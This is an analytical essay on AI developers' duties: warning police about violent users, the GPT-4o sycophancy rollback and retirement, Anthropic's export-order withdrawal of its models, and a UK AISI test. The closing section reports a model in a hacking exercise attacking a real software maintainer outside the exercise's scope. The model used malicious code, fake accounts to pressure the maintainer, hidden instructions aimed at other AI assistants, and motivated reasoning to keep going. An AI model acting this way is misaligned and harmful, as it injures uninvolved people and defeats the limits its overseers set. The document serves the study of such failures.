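A person with no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. If someone volunteers to watch children on a beach, the parents may stop watching, so the volunteer has to watch them carefully. As a rule, the law imposes this duty only if the careless helper made the danger worse, took over a task that someone else owed to the victim, or led people to rely on the help.

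OpenAI set up a system to detect threats of violence and decide whether to refer them. British Columbia also alleges that the company "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe". But it is hard to find anyone in Tumbler Ridge who relied on OpenAI's reviewers, since few residents probably knew they existed. And the review by itself put no one in more danger than if OpenAI had not done it.

The ban makes this less clear. Closing the account removed the conversations the reviewers had been reading but did nothing about the person who wrote them. If the ban had worked, she could have moved to a competitor whose staff knew nothing of her history. A company that bans a possible killer and tells nobody protects its service more than it protects the public. I would not call this worse than doing nothing, but the company did not use the most valuable thing its monitoring produced, which was information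 about a possible threat.

A court should be careful with this exception, though. If setting up a review team created a new duty, companies would have a reason not to set one up.

### What the courts and Canada have done so far

OpenAI is also fighting a similar case over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiff, whose husband died there, says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The parties also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the company's conduct, and the plaintiff argues that it does not, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If OpenAI's account is right, the most important difference between the cases is that its staff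 had read and argued about the conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case, while in Florida the company could see the conversations but did not know what was in them.

American judges might not decide the Canadian cases. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them so that the plaintiffs would have to sue in British Columbia. It argued that the shooting raised questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It also said most of the witnesses and records were in British Columbia. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the user.

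OpenAI might not fare better under Canadian law. Canada has no general duty to rescue strangers either, but its Supreme Court has treated businesses differently from private people. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), it held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a person whom a drunk guest later injured on the road. The court explained that a bar can owe such a duty because it profits from selling alcohol, can monitor how much its customers drink and operates under rules meant to protect the public. A company that serves an AI model also profits from its users and can monitor what they do. The comparison is imperfect because alcohol makes nearly everyone a worse driver, while most people who use a chatbot become no more dangerous.

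Even if a court finds a duty, the plaintiffs must show that a careful company would have reported the account and that the report would probably have prevented the deaths. In Tarasoff, the campus police knew about Poddar and still let him go. The RCMP would have had much longer to act, about eight months, but nobody yet knows what they would have found or could have done.

No court had ruled on OpenAI's liability by early December 2026. A hearing on its motion to dismiss is scheduled for February 11, 2027, according to EconoTimes.

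Canada's response has so far relied heavily on promises from OpenAI. After meeting federal ministers in February, the company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return and periodically review the thresholds of its automatic systems. These promises do not bind other developers. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

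In the United States, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when a user indicates a plan to hurt others.

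### How many innocent people would a company report?

A mandatory policy is complicated because planned attacks are so rare that most of a classifier's flags will be false alarms, as they were in the hacking example. The following numbers are all assumptions, chosen to show the effect of human review and the drawbacks of a lower referral threshold.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, and one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, plans an attack in a given year. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90% of the planners, or 108 people, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 120,000 people. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

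If the company reported every flagged user to the police, many would be novelists, gamers or people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. The police would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

Human review greatly increases the share of referrals that are correct. If reviewers pass on 80% of the real planners they see and only 1% of the false alarms, the police receive about 86 correct referrals and 1,200 wrong ones, so about one in 15 is correct. That rate is still low, but police often follow up less promising tips.

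Reviewing the flags would also take less work than one might expect. If each takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 40,000 hours, or roughly 22 people working full-time for a year. Difficult cases would take longer and need experts, but a company with over a billion users can't reasonably say this is too expensive.

Now suppose the company lowers its referral threshold, so that the reviewers pass on 95% of the planners and 5% of the false alarms.

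| Group | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Users the classifier flags | 108 | About 120,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Users the company refers, higher threshold | 86 | 1,200 | About 1 in 15 |
| Users the company refers, lower threshold | 103 | 6,000 | About 1 in 59 |

With the lower threshold, the developer refers about 16 more planners and about 4,800 more innocent people to the police, or roughly 300 innocent people for each extra planner. Some planners would not go through with an attack, and a referral would not always stop those who would. If one in ten of the extra correct referrals prevented an attack, about 3,000 more innocent people would be referred for each attack prevented.

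Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how the police respond. If an officer checks some records and perhaps visits for a friendly conversation, 3,000 such checks seem justified to prevent a massacre. If armed officers break down doors, the referrals may get people killed. So it makes little sense to choose a threshold without also agreeing with the police on how they will respond.

These figures don't excuse OpenAI's decision in June 2025. The rate of one in 1,100 applies to accounts that a classifier has flagged and nobody has read. About a dozen people had discussed this account, and some of them wanted to call the police. The chance of real danger by then was surely far higher than for a typical flag, though still uncertain.

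### Why imminence is the wrong test

The old threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Credibility is a sensible requirement because it separates a plan from a story. Imminence is harder to defend. It makes sense as a test for using force, since the police shouldn't shoot someone over a crime that might happen next year. But a developer who makes a referral is only asking the police to find out more, which is most useful when there is still plenty of time.

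The shooter attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her account. Requiring a threat to be imminent rules out early warnings, and by the time an attack is imminent, the user may have stopped talking to the chatbot or switched to another. OpenAI's new criteria help by no longer requiring a stated target, means or timing, but they still refer to a risk of imminent violence.

A better rule would require a referral when trained reviewers who have read the conversations find a serious possibility that the user will try to kill or badly injure someone, even if an attack doesn't seem imminent. If the reviewers disagree, an outside expert in threat assessment could decide within a fixed time. The company could send less urgent cases to a mental health crisis team where one exists. Under this rule OpenAI should probably have referred the June 2025 account, although outsiders can't be sure without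 seeing everything the reviewers saw.

### The objection from privacy

Many people object that a company shouldn't read its users' private conversations and report them to the state. The objection is serious even if the company makes few mistakes. Somebody who is afraid of their own thoughts may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a person, and may stop if they know a stranger might read the conversation.

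Justice William Clark made a similar argument in his *Tarasoff* dissent. He thought that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or withhold important information, and that violence would increase as a result. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). He compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This is one study of a rare crime, and its findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.

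The objection is much stronger against a wide duty covering drug use, politics or ordinary anger than against a narrow duty covering threats to life. In the example, no person would ever read most users' conversations. Reviewers would read some of the conversations of about 120,000 users, and the police would learn of 1,200 users under the higher threshold. These intrusions matter, but a company can reduce them by sending the police only the relevant passages and by finding out how each referral ended, so that it can correct criteria that flag the wrong people.

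Privacy law doesn't seem to forbid developers from warning the police. The US Stored Communications Act limits when certain services may disclose what their users write, but it makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Judge Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. But the Act's exception covers only emergencies that require disclosure without delay, which may be one reason companies adopted language about imminent harm. A legislature that wants earlier warnings should say clearly that companies may give them.

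This reply doesn't address the problem of police who would misuse a warning. ChatGPT has users all over the world, and some governments would treat a call for protest as a threat of violence. A duty to warn should apply only where the company can reasonably expect the police to respond lawfully. Companies would find it awkward to decide which countries qualify, but a single worldwide rule would be worse.

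### The incentive not to look

The other objection is that liability for what a company knows will reward companies that know less. The case against OpenAI is strong largely because its system flagged the account and its staff read it. If it had employed no reviewers, it could have answered, as it did in Florida, that it could not have known. Other developers might decide it's safer to dismiss their reviewers or to store as little as possible.

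American law already has this weakness in another area. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. Many large companies search anyway, because they care about the problem or their reputation. A company that prefers not to know can choose not to search without breaking the reporting rule.

The remedy is to make the duty to monitor independent of the duty to warn. *Tarasoff* did something like this for therapists, who are responsible for dangers they should have recognised as well as those they did. A developer that serves a powerful chatbot to the public should likewise be responsible for dangers that reasonable monitoring would have found. Dismissing its reviewers would then not help it in court, because it would have to explain why it had none.

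A duty to warn needs to protect companies that assess a risk carefully but misjudge it, or they may report everyone to be safe. American banks must monitor and report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from customers' lawsuits when they do. They file millions of reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. An AI company that could be sued only for staying silent would also report too much, and innocent users would suffer.

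The law should therefore protect a company's decision to refer a user to the police, or not to, only if a trained person has read the conversations and recorded the reasons for the decision. A company in OpenAI's position would then have to produce its reviewers' reasons, and a court could judge whether they were reasonable given what the company knew in June 2025.

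## Two withdrawals: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and Anthropic's models in June 2026

A developer that serves a model can withdraw it from everyone at once. A recall affects every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, while closing an account or calling the police affects people the company suspects of wrongdoing.

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026 because of a government order.

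### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

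The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. OpenAI combines several signals into the score, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), OpenAI said more briefly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

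Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, but this is weak evidence in its favour because people usually enjoy flattery.

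The best warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the update. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

Staff then spent two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

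The episode lasted about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 of them was in a state where encouragement could lead to something dangerous, that would be 5,000 people. The rollback couldn't retract the replies they had already received.

The ability to reverse a launch may also tempt a company to launch on weaker evidence. OpenAI's promised reforms partly address this. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

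### From limiting one user to shutting down a model

Two years earlier, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had described what a developer can do when a model it serves turns out to be dangerous. It is mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody design a pathogen, but most of its measures also suit smaller problems.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do |
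|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications |
| Limits on capability | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory of a conversation, or train a dangerous ability away |
| Limits on use | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and using other tools |
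| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power, or destroy the model |

A developer can combine these. For example, it could withdraw a model from the public but keep it running for emergency services that have no substitute for it.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In preparation, the developer decides which threats to expect, what evidence should trigger a response and who has the authority to act. It also agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. In monitoring, it watches for that evidence and investigates it. In execution, it contains the damage, then tries to fix the cause. When it contacts customers, it starts with those whose safety depends on the model. In recovery, it tests the fix, decides whether to restore the model and works out why it missed the problem.

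One of their invented scenarios shows why preparation matters. A model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. The security team realizes that something has gone badly wrong at five in the morning, when the chief executive is asleep. The head of the team shuts the model down anyway, because the company's plan already authorizes it.

OpenAI's rollback withdrew one version from the market and restored the previous one. Withdrawal is at the severe end of the range, but users lost very little because the older version was nearly as useful. A change to the system prompt contained the problem until the rollback was ready. Monitoring and execution went fairly well, and the follow-up was unusually open. Preparation was the weak stage because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have triggered a response before launch.

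### When OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI faced much more resistance when it withdrew GPT-4o altogether. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

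For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and two weeks was short notice for someone who had talked to the model almost every day for a year. But by then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. The warmth that made some users attached to the model may have been dangerous for others, and OpenAI could not fully satisfy both groups.

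### Duties like a trustee's

A developer may owe more to people who have relied on its model for months than a shop owes to its customers. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer has fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes to the person whose money they manage.

Lange starts with three features of the relationship between developer and user. The developer has continuing *control* over things that matter to the user's welfare, because it decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. The user is *vulnerable* to those decisions and can't inspect the training or the monitoring. The user also comes to *rely* on the developer's judgment after sharing personal information, adjusting the assistant and perhaps growing fond of it.

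These features aren't sufficient, since an employer has a lot of control over an employee's life without being a trustee. Lange also requires an *undertaking*, meaning that the developer has led the user to expect it to act in the user's interest, and the user reasonably relies on this. A developer can give an undertaking through design as well as in words. An assistant built for advice or companionship appears attentive and concerned, which encourages users to trust it. Lange thinks even a general-purpose assistant meets the condition if someone has used it for months and told it a lot about themselves.

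Four duties follow. Loyalty forbids the developer from putting its interest in keeping users engaged above their welfare. Care requires it to make competent, informed decisions. Candour requires it to tell users about important changes. Good faith limits its reasons for changing a model that people rely on.

The duty of care includes a duty to find out about harm. Suppose a man prone to delusions talks every evening to a chatbot that agrees with him a little too readily. No single conversation looks alarming, and he is badly placed to notice that his beliefs are drifting. The developer could see the pattern by studying many long conversations. Lange argues that a developer that could detect such a harm and doesn't has already breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

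The developer has to make only a reasonable effort, but Lange doesn't want it to be the sole judge of what is reasonable. If the developer says monitoring would cost too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine its costs and systems and publish their findings. The developer may design a service to protect privacy, but not to keep itself ignorant.

On this account, the April 2025 update was mainly a failure of care and candour. Lange treats satisfaction ratings as an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying on them too heavily is normally a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal when a company knows about the fault and leaves it in place because correcting it would reduce engagement. OpenAI corrected the fault within days.

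The most serious objection is that a developer has to watch people more closely to protect them. Lange accepts that the obligation to know is "also a form of power over the user". Detecting a gradual change in one person requires linking months of their most private conversations, which is more intrusive than checking a single message for threats. Linking them also creates a record that hackers might steal or a government might demand.

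A partial answer is that the developer often doesn't need to know who is being harmed. If a study of anonymised conversations shows that a model tends to reinforce delusions, the developer can retrain the model for everyone. OpenAI fixed the flattery without identifying the people it had affected. But retraining wouldn't help a user already in serious trouble. The developer could let people opt in to closer monitoring, but someone losing touch with reality may be the least likely to do so. Lange recognises that the duty of care can conflict with privacy but doesn't settle how to balance them.

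Another objection is that a trustee usually serves a few people with similar interests, while a developer serves millions who want different things. Some users loved GPT-4o's manner, but it may have harmed others. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, which is a significant gap because almost any change to a popular model creates them.

Awkwardly, the duty of good faith can rule out changes that are good for users. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant argue with users more, correctly believing that this is better for them. The developer announces and explains the change, and expects to lose business. Lange thinks it has still exceeded its authority, because users didn't agree to have the assistant reshaped around the developer's idea of what is good for them. The developer can avoid much of the problem by letting users choose between versions, and it may always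 make changes that the law or other people's safety requires. But it would be a mistake to let an assistant keep reinforcing people's delusions just because they had got used to it.

Legal scholars have also objected to treating technology companies as fiduciaries at all. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that these companies' interests conflict too deeply with their users', and that the label could distract from stronger regulation. Lange replies by applying fiduciary duties only to assistants that people use over a long period, and by treating those duties as an addition to regulation.

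Even if Lange is right, these duties protect only users. They don't cover what a developer owes to the victims of a hacker or gunman who used its model, so they supplement the general duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Mythos had some safeguards removed, while Fable had classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

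Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law can apply within the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

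The government's reason was that somebody had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. It disclosed no specific finding about national security. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the problem. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

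The government loosened the restrictions in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and on July 1 it made Fable available worldwide again.

The case covers much of the range of corrections that O'Brien and colleagues describe. The order formally restricted one group of users, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't tell who belonged to that group. It then restored access with milder corrections, first admitting approved users and then using a better filter. With better preparation, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving customers whose nationality it had checked, although checking every user's identity would reduce their privacy.

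Americans lost access under an order that didn't apply to them. Organisations that used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems also lost it, although the measure was meant to stop hackers. Businesses also had to find out where they were using the models. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that a company's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model without any employee logging in, and that each request could count as an export.

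Still, the damage was probably much smaller than it would have been a year later. Fable had been public for only three days, so not many people can have come to depend on it, and the order did not apply to Anthropic's other models.

### A licence in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) says that a system of de facto licensing of AI models has since emerged. An executive order in early June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release and stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence. The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner notes that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participating developers can still share their models with other governments.

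A developer has good reason to take part in a voluntary review if the government can remove its product in an afternoon. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only.

The arrangement is worse for developers than a licence in one respect, because under a licence a company would know that it may sell its product unless it breaks the conditions. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before release and worked with it to reduce the risks, but the government still imposed export controls.

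Lawyers also disagree about whether the June order was legal. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the unpublished letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. One, in a 2018 law, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is part of the rules on exports that might help foreign military intelligence.

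The main argument against the order is that these rules don't fit a model that users access remotely. The Cato Institute quotes Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who say the rules were made for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A person who uses Fable receives new answers to their own questions, not the model itself. In older guidance, the Commerce Department itself generally treated running software on an American server for foreign customers as providing a service, not exporting the software.

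Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the opposing case. Export controls have long covered software and know-how as well as physical goods, and an advanced model has the kind of civilian and military uses they exist to govern. If officials believed that foreigners could use the bypass to get help with hacking, it was cautious to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) adds that courts give the government a lot of leeway on national security, so Anthropic would not necessarily have won.

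Others object to how the government chose its target. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recalls that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court over the label in June. The Cato Institute argues that if the restrictions were necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' models too.

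This history doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. Officials had seen a bypass of Fable's safeguards and may not have seen one for rival models. But they published neither their evidence nor any criteria, so outsiders can't rule out punishment. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and the legal question remains open.

### When a developer owes a recall

A developer should withdraw a model when leaving it available is likely to cause serious harm and no narrower correction would work in time. Both conditions are necessary because a recall burdens so many innocent people. If a few accounts cause the danger, the developer should close those accounts instead.

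OpenAI clearly had a duty to its users to roll back the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The model's flattery affected ordinary conversations, so OpenAI could not solve the problem by blocking particular users. A better, earlier version was ready, and users lost almost nothing by going back to it.

The Anthropic case is harder to judge. If the bypass gave the public the hacking abilities of Mythos, a short withdrawal was justified while Anthropic built a better filter. If it gave them only what they could get from other public models, the withdrawal achieved little. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with a classifier, so a narrower correction was possible, but it may not have been ready on June 12.

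The disruption a recall causes also depends on timing. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it had started producing abuse, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a scientific-writing model that made things up, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had built anything on these models yet. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it. It therefore makes sense to recall a new model on fairly weak evidence, since a few days' pause disrupts little. Before shutting down an old model that hospitals or power companies use, the developer should require stronger evidence and try harder to find a partial measure.

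Developers also have commercial reasons to wait too long before withdrawing a model. A company that withdraws one loses income at once and may permanently lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying shipowners, who pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. AI companies could contribute to a fund that partly compensates any member that has to withdraw a model, with rules to prevent abuse.

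### People who depend on the model

In an emergency, a developer can't give notice before withdrawing a model, but it can prepare by telling customers in advance that the model may disappear and requiring those in sensitive fields to have a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend refunds or credits, and contract terms that don't put the developer under pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. They admit that a substitute may fail. An older model, for example, may be unable to process long instructions that a business wrote for a newer one.

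A planned retirement is different because the developer chooses the date. Lange thinks users should get advance notice, reasons they can understand, a reasonable time to adjust and, where possible, a copy of their history to take elsewhere. A study of the companion app Replika is part of the evidence for taking this seriously. It found that posts related to mental health in the app's online community rose about fivefold after an update changed the companions' behaviour without warning. The increase suggests that many people were distressed, though such posts don't measure illness.

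By this standard, OpenAI should have given more than two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, especially after promising plenty of notice. Several months would have been reasonable unless it believed the model was dangerous, in which case it should have said so. It did not have to keep the model forever, since old models cost money to run and newer ones may be safer. Releasing the weights so that attached users could keep their companion would not have been a good solution either, because OpenAI would then have lost the ability to correct any harm the model went on causing.

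Companies can also avoid creating some of this dependence. Lange argues that an assistant shouldn't express commitments that its developer isn't prepared to keep. If a company might withdraw a companion next year, the companion shouldn't tell a lonely person that it will always be there.

### Who should decide

O'Brien and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to order a correction, but they give useful examples. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line could pull a cord to stop production. In Covid-19 vaccine trials, a company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. Restarting a trial therefore required more people to agree than pausing it did.

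This is a good example for AI developers to follow. Mistakenly pausing a model for a few days usually does less harm than mistakenly leaving it running, so a developer's security staff should be able to stop a model without waiting for the chief executive. Someone from outside the company should be involved in the decision to restore it, at least after a serious incident.

However, people who have the authority to stop something may not use it. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button, although any of them was allowed to. He died ten days later. A company therefore needs to make particular people responsible for stopping a model, as well as giving them permission.

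Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. When a stop had been possible, economic, social and informational harms mostly continued for lack of legal or institutional authority, while physical harms and harms from systems that act on their own mostly continued for lack of technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the details may contain errors. The 80% figure also probably overstates how often systems go unstopped, because a stop that prevents harm may never be recorded. Still, the result suggests that a working off switch often isn't enough.

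A government needs some power to order a recall because a company may be too slow or may not care about harm to outsiders. Anthropic accepted this while objecting to the June order, but it wanted the power to be part of a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Perez finds that American law provides no such process. Neither federal law nor the executive order specifies who may halt an AI system or on what evidence.

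Such a law could let officials act within hours but require them to give the company their reasons immediately and show a judge their evidence soon afterwards, in private if the evidence is secret. The order could lapse after perhaps two weeks unless an independent technical body confirmed the danger. It should also state what the developer must fix before it can restore the model. Something similar happened in June, when the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the bypass, but nothing required the government to do so.

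### The objection from concentrated power

Custody lets one company decide what millions of people may use. The June order strengthened this objection to custody, because one letter to one company was enough to remove a model from users worldwide, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead. Shevlane also imagines a central service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use each one and for what. Custody could even restrain the powerful, for instance by denying a model to a government that wanted it for political repression.

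The June case shows that the reply is correct but incomplete. The government took an access decision out of the company's hands, but this hardly spread power more widely. It gave control over the same model to a second powerful institution, which was in the middle of a legal fight with the developer. A government that can order a model's withdrawal could also punish a developer that refuses to help with repression, which weakens Shevlane's last point. Decisions made outside the company reduce the concentration of power only if the people who make them must follow published rules, give reasons and answer to a court.

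Competition also helps. When Fable disappeared, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. But competition also makes a justified recall less effective, because dangerous users can switch too, and one supplier's recall can't remove a capability that other suppliers still offer.

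Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the new American framework covers advanced closed models but not open ones, and that it places no restrictions on open models after release. The developer of a dangerous closed model may therefore face a government review that it could avoid by releasing the weights, after which nobody could recall the model.

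## The UK AI Security Institute test of July 2026: when the model itself does wrong

On July 28, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, the UK AI Security Institute discovered that the same underlying model had attacked real people during a test. The institute, a government research body, was testing Mythos 5, the version Anthropic gives to approved organisations. Nobody had asked the model to attack anyone outside the exercise.

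In the espionage and Tumbler Ridge cases, a person did the harm. The flattering GPT-4o update was dangerous even without a malicious user, but mainly to the people who talked to it. Mythos 5 targeted someone who had nothing to do with the test.

### What the institute asked for and what the model did

To measure how well AI models can hack, the institute gave them a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions, reproduced in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), told the model to try other methods if its first approach failed. The task put a few computers off limits, but the list didn't cover everyone else's computers on the internet. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026),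 the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet either.

Two protections were missing from the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and that the safeguards against hacking that come with Fable 5 were off. Testing without safeguards shows how dangerous a model can be. It also resembled some real use, because approved organisations receive Mythos 5 without Fable's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

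In the most serious run, Mythos 5 looked for a way into the simulated network through a small software project on the public internet that belonged to a real person and had no connection with the exercise. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they install. The model submitted a change containing malicious code, then made several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

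UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs, including this one, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

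The institute was running the test, so it was best placed to see and stop the attack, but it introduced real-time monitoring of its tests only afterwards. Its security team found the attack because data was leaving the system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but an attack that sent no unusual traffic might have continued for much longer.

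Anthropic could presumably have cut off the model too, if it had known. Its researchers studied the full records under terms the two organisations agreed for the investigation.

### Replaying the attack

During the test, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the people it was attacking as "personas" invented for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. The institute tested whether it would and published the results in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) gives a shorter account.

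During long tasks, software normally replaces a model's record of its work with a summary when the record gets too long to process, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed the misleading language about personas. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, or that an attack would affect real people.

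Starting from each version of the summary, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing the tested model did could reach anyone. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, even though about four were enough for it to usually answer correctly, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it complied in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

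When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave reasons that didn't support the answer. In 90% of its responses it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

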